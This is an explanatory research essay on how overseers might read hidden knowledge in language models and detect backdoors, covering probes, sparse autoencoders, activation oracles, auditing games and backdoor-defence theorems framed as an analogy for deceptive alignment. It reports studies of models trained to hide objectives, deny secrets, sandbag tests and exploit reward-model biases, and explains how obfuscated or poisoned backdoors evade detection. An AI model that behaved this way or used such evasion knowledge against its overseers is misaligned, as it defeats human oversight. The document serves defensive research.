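They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure. In BERT, an early language model, a probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits, while the best result from a more restricted probe was 23. Yet none of BERT's own attention heads produced patterns closely resembling grammatical trees, so it is unclear whether the heads extract the structure, even though they could.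 Under the readout argument, an interpreter can read knowledge that a network uses, but being able to read knowledge doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Usable information

How much an overseer can read depends on which decoders it can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this as follows. Let X be the activations, Y the variable, and V the class of decoders available to the overseer. Each decoder gives a probability to every possible value of Y, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true value. The usable information is

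> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that decoders in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest they can reach when they see it. If V contains every possible decoder, this is the ordinary (Shannon) measure of information.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b. When the diamond is present, the network adds 3 to a and 4 to b. The lighting adds 4u to a and subtracts 3u from b, where u varies widely. Neither activation is a reliable guide to the diamond by itself, but 3a + 4b is always 25 when the diamond is present and 0 when it isn't, because the effects of the lighting cancel out. The network has stored the diamond's presence along one direction. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can read this information perfectly. If the diamond is present half the time, the activations contain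 one bit of information about it that linear probes can use.

Now suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the diamond is present when exactly one of them is 1, so its presence is the parity of the two bits. A linear probe would compute wa + vb and report a diamond if the result was above a threshold t. To be right whenever the diamond is present, it needs w > t and v > t, so w + v must be more than 2t. To be right whenever the diamond is absent, it needs t to be at least 0 and w + v to be at most t. No weights can meet all these conditions, because 2t is at least t when t is at least 0. A linear probe gets its lowest loss by giving a probability of 50% every time, so it can extract no usable information, even though a and b together determine the answer.

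One extra neuron makes the XOR of two bits, a and b, linearly readable, because a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the network uses this variable, its later layers must compute something equivalent, and they may leave the result where a linear probe can read it. Computation can therefore create usable information, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, although it cannot create Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but very little that a limited decoder can use.

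A decoder can also exist but be infeasible to learn. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain the same Shannon information as the plain text but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Suppose a network encrypts a variable in one layer and decrypts it in a later one. The later layer is a decoder, but a probe learning to decrypt from examples would have to break the encryption. An overseer with the weights could copy the later layer instead, if it knew which part of the network to copy. Ordinary networks have no obvious reason to encrypt anything, but training a network against a readout can weaken the readout, since training can reduce the penalty by changing how the network represents the variable.

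### From labels to no labels

If people can label examples, learning a decoder is an ordinary machine learning problem. Xu and colleagues prove that an overseer can estimate usable information from labelled samples if the class of decoders isn't too complex. The error typically shrinks as 1/√N for N samples, so a hundred times as many labels reduce it about tenfold.

This guarantee applies only to cases that resemble the labelled ones. In the SmartVault example, labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because the two agree on every case that people understand. To read what people can't check, the overseer has to identify the right decoder some other way.

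In 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* proposed doing this with contrast-consistent search, which relies on a logical property of truth. Researchers turn a question such as "Is a whale a fish?" into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe reads the model's activations on each statement and gives it a probability of being true, p₊ for yes and p₋ for no. Training minimises

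> (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything. Neither term requires knowing which of the two statements is true. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

However, arbitrary features also satisfy these conditions, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. For example, a probe could give 1 to the yes statement and 0 to the no statement when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so its loss is zero, but its answers don't depend on which statement is true. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised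 methods of this kind picked out whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

A later method, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and adjusts for the differences between groups before training the probe, which removes some prominent features unrelated to knowledge. But a simulated character's beliefs are also consistent, and they may be just as prominent as the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble telling the two apart. Identification is harder than learning from labels because a consistency condition can't rule out a rival feature that also meets it, even where a label would contradict that feature.

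### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to list all of a network's features first and look for the relevant one afterwards. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of directions and approximating each activation as a sum of a few of them:

> activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here the d's are the directions, and the f's are their strengths, most of which are zero for any given input. One dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 directions and uses about 114 at a time. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, so it needs no labels. After training, a person or an AI model looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and names what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes.

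If each direction matches a concept that the network uses, an overseer can discover concepts it didn't think to look for. But the training objective doesn't guarantee a match. In the parity example, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the layer perfectly with one direction for a and another for b, and the list would contain no entry for the diamond.

If the directions matched a model's concepts, a probe that used only a few of them should do especially well when labels are scarce or unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then chose again with sparse autoencoder probes included.

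With plenty of balanced data, a sparse autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the final test fell slightly. The probes also did not improve average performance when there were few examples, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than simple probes on inputs that differed from the training data.

This counts against the idea that sparse autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses. But all these tests supplied labels, so they didn't measure how well the dictionaries help someone without labels form hypotheses.

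### Auditing games

An auditing game tests this more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group tries to discover it without being told what it is. The first group can check the answer because it planted the behaviour.

In a 2025 game, human teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later attempt at the same audit by an AI investigator, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success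 rate to 42%.

Another of Anthropic's agents had the easier task of writing a test for a behaviour that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, the test separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. The tasks were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they fit the pattern that checking a hypothesis is easier than finding one.

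Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning the original game, but the tools may have read less from the activations than this suggests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the documents used to plant the objective, so it may have worked partly as a search engine for those documents.

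*AuditBench* compares kinds of access on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool used a second AI system to write many fragments of text for the model to continue. This raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model.

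Tools that examined the models' internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but there were exceptions, such as a model sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs.

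Some failures came from the investigator. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An overseer can therefore have the right clue in a readout and still not reach the right hypothesis.

Cywiński and colleagues found a more basic limit. They trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. Some models hinted at a secret word, some tailored advice to the user's gender, and others followed instructions hidden in encoded text. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, information from the trained models' activations helped it considerably in most settings.

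When the prompt asked about the secret directly, the best methods again used only text. One method began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish. Such methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the user's gender and the encoded instructions but did worse on secret words. Tools that read activations were less effective, because a model can refuse to answer a direct question without retrieving the secret. The readout argument covers only knowledge that a network is using at the time, so an overseer also has to find an input that makes the network use the relevant knowledge.

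Methods that rely on text can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to deliberately underperform on tests, and the other team couldn't reliably identify them. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not expose the models. Deception probes correctly flagged one of them, but they also wrongly flagged models with other odd behaviours, and the auditors couldn't tell which results to trust.

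Auditors have done better when the model isn't hiding anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test in which a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and cleared two harmless ones.

### Models that describe activations

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe a model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from one model into the input of a second, which started as a copy of the first. They trained the second model to answer questions about the activations, using questions with known answers, such as what instructions the first model had received. They also trained it to predict the text that came before or after the activations.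 For a model with 8 billion parameters, this training took 10 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model itself.

The oracles were then tested on secrets unlike anything in their training. On the models that Cywiński and colleagues had designed, they identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. These results support the hope that a decoder can generalise from facts people can label to facts they can't. But the oracles' answers were often wrong and rarely expressed uncertainty.

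The oracles also missed much of what the models knew. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracles activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. The oracles correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for three open models, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models could answer more than 80% of such questions when asked directly. Reading a name may not cause a model to retrieve everything it knows about the person.

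An oracle can also appear to read a model's knowledge when it is only reconstructing the model's input. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), on some tasks descriptions of activations add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the input text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this as a problem with existing oracles, along with vague and invented answers. Secrets that training put into the weights make a better test because the input doesn't contain them.

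Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no labelled answers about what activations mean. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second copy reconstructs h from that text alone. Training minimises the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

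Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game. That model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the systems that score answers in training, have 52 biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases without admitting it. AI investigators using a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the description of the activations.

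A sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents didn't help. It had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder had not been trained on the documents either, but it started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from them. This is some evidence that an overseer can keep up with a model by sharing its weights. However, the result depended on the layer, because descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

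An overseer who has the original version of a model can also compare it with the modified version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of the version with a secret word and describes the difference. This method revealed the word for most of the models tested.

But without labels, the identification problem returns. Training rewards a text that allows an accurate reconstruction, even if parts of the text are false. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several words.

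*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an even clearer case from a similar system. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore distinguish one activation from others without including what an overseer wants to know.

More training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tested whether descriptions of a small model's activations could reveal things the model had picked up but couldn't reliably report, such as when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, the model, Qwen3-8B, answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. But after the first 100 rounds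 of training, the descriptions became less informative about when books were written, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction. In other cases, an autoencoder may not yet have learned to report something that training rewards, and more training could correct this. The information may also be missing from the activations.

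They suspect this last explanation in a test that asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder improved the results. Whether the hint caused the answer depends on what the model would have done without it, which the model doesn't need to compute to produce its answer. The same limit applies to hidden triggers. On an ordinary input, the model with the factoring trigger only has to represent that its check failed, not what it would do if the check succeeded.

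## When does being able to learn a class guarantee being able to defend it?

An overseer that can't find a hidden trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalises this task as a game and proves when the overseer can win. Its results are the closest thing to a theorem for the matching claim. If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, the overseer can efficiently detect backdoors in it, but under standard cryptographic assumptions some larger classes can't be defended.

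### The backdoor game

An attacker and a defender agree on a class of functions, each of which takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The attacker knows the defender's method. They then play as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different output from f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
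4. The referee tosses a coin. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender gets the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D and run the function on them. It never sees both f and f*. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

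The defender needs an input to judge because an attacker can plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of the model alone will reveal, as *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) explains.

The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each function outputs 1 for a single password and 0 for every other string, and all strings are equally likely. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could make x* the password of f and give f* some other random password. Whether the defender received f with a random string or f* with x*, it would see a function with a random password and a random string that almost certainly wasn't that password, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

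Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f first, and x* is almost certainly not the password of f. The attacker can then change the output on x* only by making x* the password of f*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the input opens the lock and will almost never be wrong.

### VC dimension

The attacker's freedom depends on how flexible the class is. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

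The class of rules that label a vaccine shipment as spoiled if it got warmer than some threshold t has a VC dimension of 1. Any one shipment can be labeled as spoiled or fine, depending on the threshold, but no threshold can label a shipment that reached 5°C as spoiled and one that reached 10°C as fine. This limits the attacker, because moving the threshold far enough to change one shipment's label also changes the label of every shipment between it and the original threshold. If ε is 1%, the attacker can plant a backdoor only when the trigger is among the 1% of shipments just above the original threshold or the 1% just below it.

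Larger classes have more room for exceptions. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the best confidence that a defender with unlimited computation can achieve. For a class with VC dimension d, it is

> max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means a quantity that grows in proportion to d × ε. As classes grow, confidence tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The proof also gives the constants. The best defender's failure rate is at most 15dε, and at least (d − 1)ε/2 until it reaches 1/2, the rate for guessing.

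The lower limit comes from a simple attack. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives each of them except one probability ε, and gives the last one the remaining probability. The attacker then labels the inputs at random to get f. When the referee draws one of the rare inputs as the trigger, the attacker changes only that input's label to get f*. Since f* is also a random labelling, it looks no more unusual than f.

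With a VC dimension of 100 and ε = 0.01, the 99 rare inputs together have a 99% probability. When the defender receives one of them, it can only guess, so it can't win more than 50.5% of games. More computation wouldn't help, because the defender has the same information in both cases.

### Relearning and voting

When ε is small enough, the defender can win by working out what f outputs on the suspicious input. It doesn't have f, but the function it received agrees with f almost everywhere, so it can learn an approximation of f from random examples. It can then check whether the approximation and the function it received give the same output on the suspicious input.

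Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 200,000 random inputs and records the function's output on each.
2. Using only these examples, it predicts the output on the suspicious input. A known prediction method is wrong at most 0.05% of the time on average, which is the VC dimension divided by one more than the number of examples.
3. It repeats both steps many times with fresh examples.
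4. It rejects if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

If the defender has f, a false alarm requires at least half the predictions to be wrong. Since only 0.05% are wrong on average, this happens in at most 0.1% of games.

If the defender has f*, a prediction can go wrong in two ways. First, the examples may include a bad input, meaning one on which f and f* disagree. The chance of this is at most 20%, because the defender draws 200,000 inputs and each is bad with probability at most one in a million. With thousands of independent sets of examples, it is very unlikely that a quarter or more will contain a bad input. Second, the prediction method may make a mistake even when all its examples are good. The chance that this makes a quarter of the predictions wrong is at most 0.2%.

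For the backdoor to escape detection, at least half of the predictions must be wrong, so one of these two causes must account for errors in at least a quarter of all predictions. The coin toss makes f and f* equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most the average of 0.1% and 0.2%, or 0.15%.

The number of examples is a compromise. With two million examples, each prediction would be more accurate, but up to 86% of the sets could contain a bad input. When ε is 0.01, the same compromise allows only 20 examples, far too few to learn a function from a class with a VC dimension of 100. For this class, the 15dε bound is better than guessing only when ε is below about one in 3,000.

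Christiano and colleagues describe this defence as a kind of regularisation, which replaces a function with a more normal one that behaves similarly. If the attacker is allowed to change very little, f* has to be an unusual member of its class, and relearning is unlikely to reproduce what makes it unusual.

They also analyse a defence that doesn't relearn anything. The defender picks a random function h from the neighbourhood of the function f′ that it received, then checks whether h and f′ agree on the suspicious input. The probability of picking h is proportional to

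> P(h) × exp(−m × |h − f′|)

where P(h) is a weight fixed beforehand, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and m controls how strongly the defender prefers close neighbours.

Replacing f with f* multiplies the probability of picking any function h by at most exp(2mε), which is about 7.4 if m = 1/ε. If 0.1% of the functions picked around f disagree with f on x*, then at most 0.74% of those picked around f* disagree with f there. At least 99% therefore give the original output on x*, which exposes the backdoor.

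The guarantee is slightly weaker than for relearning and voting, but the defender needs only one function. The defender might find a suitable one with little compute by randomly changing a network's parameters, without training a new network. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising for catching real backdoors.

### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method in Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time, so the theorem shows only that the defender has enough information to win. To account for running time, Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, whenever ε is below some threshold. The threshold must be at least one over a polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition needs a threshold because even a defender with unlimited computation can't reach that confidence when ε is large.

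By Corollary 5.2, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learning algorithm and leaves the rest of the defence unchanged. The matching claim therefore holds for a large family of cases. If a learner can efficiently find any function in the class from random examples, a defender can efficiently notice when a backdoor changes that function's output on a random trigger.

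A defense can be "efficient" in the theorem's sense and still cost more than any developer would pay. For a failure rate of 1%, the proof uses 922 votes, each from a separately learned function. If relearning a $100 million model cost as much as training it, the votes would cost about $92 billion. The defender could reuse the relearned models on later inputs, and fewer votes might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the defense will cost only a small multiple of training.

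By Theorem 5.3, the converse of Corollary 5.2 is false, at least in the random oracle model, where programs can consult a huge table of random bits. In the counterexample, each function in the class has a secret n-bit key, and its output on x is the table's entry for the key followed by x. The class is hard to learn because a learner can't predict entries it hasn't seen, and searching through all the keys takes exponential time. But it is easy to defend because any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

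The defender wins that game only because the attacker has no valid backdoor to plant. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class by letting each function override the table on one input. The attacker can now always plant a backdoor, but the function's description includes the exception, so the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input matches it. The extended class is still too hard to learn.

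As awestover points out in *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, part of the defender's advantage here comes from having the whole function, while a PAC learner sees only labelled examples. The comparison is fair for the claim that oversight can match the training optimizer, because an overseer inside an AI company would have the model's weights.

### Checking how a decision tree reaches its answer

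Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence takes less computation than learning. A tree tests one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right after each test, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing three different bits receives an eighth of them.

To defend trees with at most s leaves, the defender runs the tree on the suspicious input and notes the depth of the leaf it reaches. The defender rejects if the share of inputs that reach this leaf, 2^(−depth), is at most δ/s. This works when s is polynomial in n and ε is less than δ²/s² (Theorem 6.1).

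For example, let s be 1,000 and δ be 1%. The defender rejects any leaf that receives at most one input in 100,000, which is any leaf at depth 17 or more. The original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so its deep leaves together receive at most 1% of inputs, and it rarely triggers a false alarm.

The trigger has to reach a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. Suppose it reaches a leaf at depth 10 in the original tree and a leaf with the opposite output in the backdoored tree. The two trees then disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Together, the leaves fix at most 10 input bits plus a number equal to the second leaf's depth. The trees must disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion, so the second leaf must be at depth 24 or more, and the defender rejects it.

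This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Learning the tree would take many examples, and as far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can efficiently learn such trees from random examples alone. They call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its output on the suspicious input, without running the function on any other inputs. It comes with a proof and is based on the same idea as the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not.

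Other kinds of function can hide an unusual computation more easily. One might try to defend a logical formula by checking whether any of its "and" and "or" gates receives a combination of values that would be rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four bits, it is

> ((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃

This simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₃ and x₄)", which gives the same output as "x₃ and x₄" on every input except 1110. Longer versions follow the same pattern. With 30 bits, the formula differs from the simple one on only about one input in a billion. But however long the formula is, each gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't stand out at any gate.

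The simplified formula exposes the backdoor because, with 30 bits, its first part requires 29 bits to be 1, which happens for only about one input in 500 million. A mechanistic defence could therefore rewrite a formula before checking it, but it would need a reliable way to find a version that exposes the backdoor.

### When the defender can't win in time

No efficient defender can reliably find such a version for general Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. Theorem 5.5 states that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient procedure can tell which one a rewritten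 version came from.

The attacker in the proof changes the function's output only on the trigger, yet no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The defender can't relearn the function because its outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so examples don't help predict the correct output on the suspicious input. Reading the circuit doesn't help either, because obfuscation hides whether the circuit treats that input as a special case.

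Defence is impossible here because the defender has limited computation, not because it lacks information. For inputs of 100 bits, a single input is about one in 10^30 of all possible inputs. Even if the class had a VC dimension of a million, by Theorem 4.1 a defender with unlimited time would win with a failure rate below one in 10^22.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, this refutes the strongest form of the matching claim. A polynomial-time attacker can produce a circuit whose trigger no polynomial-time overseer can recognize, even when given both the circuit and the trigger. Both assumptions are unproved, but researchers have constructed indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions that certain problems are hard. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, though trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser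 sense.

A more powerful helper could change the result, even if the overseer doesn't trust it. In *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a person can query a function g but wants an AI to write a copy of it, f. The person queries g on n³ random inputs. Most small circuits that agree with g on all of these also agree with it on a randomly chosen trigger. The person then rejects f's output on a suspicious input unless the AI can prove, in a short exchange, that a large enough share of those circuits supports it.

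This works for all polynomial-size circuits because the AI does the exponentially large count. Like debate, it lets a weak judge check the work of something far stronger. But the person needs access to g, which an overseer would not have if g were a perfectly aligned model that nobody had built. The trigger must still be random.

Shallow circuits, which have polynomial size but only logarithmic depth, lie between decision trees and general circuits. They can compute the same functions as polynomial-size logical formulas. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they are not efficiently PAC learnable. Whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question (Question 7.1). If they are, they would be the first natural class known to be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

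The question still appears to be open as of December 2026. The notes by awestover solve a much simpler case, in which each function is a single "and" gate. A gate that requires three bits to have certain values outputs 1 on an eighth of inputs, and any other "and" gate differs from it on at least a sixteenth of inputs. The attacker therefore needs a gate with many conditions, which outputs 0 on almost every input. The attacker's change will almost certainly turn the trigger's output from 0 to 1, so the defender can reject whenever a gate with many conditions outputs 1. Circuits with even a few layers are harder, and the notes leave that case unsolved.

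### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attacker in Theorem 5.5 writes the function directly. Many real attackers can only poison the training data and must rely on training to install the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this restriction removes the advantage obfuscation gives an attacker.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and labels some training examples according to that rule. The training process depends on the rule only through these labels. If training on 10,000 such examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, anyone else with 10,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect a model that recognises them just as well. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples.

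Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one secret rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a certain position was at least 512. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and added up the results. The sequence was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

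With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models classified new sequences by the first rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. Under the second rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples, classifying 82–87% of them correctly, but hadn't learned the rule. The two sides also performed nearly equally when Kaneko adapted three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or statistical patterns of words.

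This matches oversight to training very closely, since the defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. But the defender does need those examples, correctly labelled and with enough triggers among them. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game gets a single suspicious input and no labels from the original function. Kaneko treats collecting representative examples as a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by keeping triggers rare. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the weights, the randomness used in training, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key.

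### How well the game fits deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In this analogy, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f* is a deceptively aligned model, D is the training distribution, and x* is an input that reveals to the model that it is no longer in training.

The condition on ε fits this case fairly well. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and trains on a trillion examples. If the deceptive model misbehaved on one training input in a billion, it would do so about 1,000 times during training, and training would probably correct it. Any misbehaviour that survives must therefore occur on around one input in a trillion or fewer, and one in a trillion is about one over the VC dimension. But the theorem's 15dε bound beats guessing only if misbehaviour is about 30 times rarer than one over the VC dimension.

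The analogy is weaker for the trigger. A deceptive model's triggers are whatever inputs it takes as evidence that training is over, rather than inputs a referee draws at random. If the model waits until 2032, the relevant inputs may never occur in the training distribution, and the learning guarantees don't cover them.

Relearning may also recreate the problem. Suppose training produced a deceptive model because deception was a natural way to do well on the training data. A defender who trains 922 new models on that model's outputs might get 922 deceptive models. In 2032, they would all vote for the same bad action, and the defender would accept it, because voting only removes errors that vary from one training run to the next.

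Other forms of regularisation have a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center notes that many of them might favour deceptive models, because reasoning about goals and consequences is a very general way to produce good behaviour. The deceptive model could then be the more "normal" of the two functions.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that some defences work even when the attacker chooses the input. These defences assume that the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. They compute the answer to the suspicious input from the model's outputs on other inputs, without trying to detect a backdoor.

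Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of x, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The function is 3x + 2, though the defender doesn't know this, and the attacker has corrupted the model's output for x = 10. The defender picks a random number, say 7, and queries the model at 17 and 24, which are one and two steps of 7 away from 10. The model returns 53 and 74. Because the function is linear, its value at 10 must be 2 × 53 − 74, or 32, which is correct.

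Each of the two queries, taken alone, is a random input, so if the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, both answers are correct at least two-thirds of the time. The defender can then repeat the process and take the most common result. To defeat this, the attacker would have to corrupt so many inputs that the model became visibly inaccurate. An older method averages the model's answers on inputs close to the suspicious one, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all of those nearby inputs.

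Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks that are close to linear functions, polynomials and some other simple classes, including shallow decision trees. The defence is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning the task from scratch. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any structure of this kind. Without such structure, no known method can reconstruct what a language model should have done in 2032 from its answers to other prompts.

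Mechanistic defences may carry over to deceptive alignment better than relearning does. A defender who could recognise the computation a deceptive model uses to conclude that training is over wouldn't need the trigger to be random. So far, the only proofs are for simple classes such as decision trees. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many detectors that use a model's internal features. Some worked well on particular tasks, but overall results were mixed.

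### Using the training history

The defender in Theorem 5.5 sees only the finished function. If it also had the attacker's secret key, it could compute the original output on the suspicious input and compare it with the function's actual output. This would make the backdoor easy to catch, however well the attacker had obfuscated the circuit.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers who train their own models might be able to detect a trigger despite obfuscation, because they can observe the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center's plan to build explanations during training depends on the same hope. But nobody has shown how to extract the equivalent of a key, which is a short string with a known use, from the enormous record of a training run.

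The Alignment Research Center proposes studying this through a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation. In other versions, the attacker would have limited compute, f would have to be learned from a dataset, or the attacker could choose any trigger meeting some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. These changes would make the game more like deceptive alignment by restricting the attacker in more realistic ways than a random trigger does.

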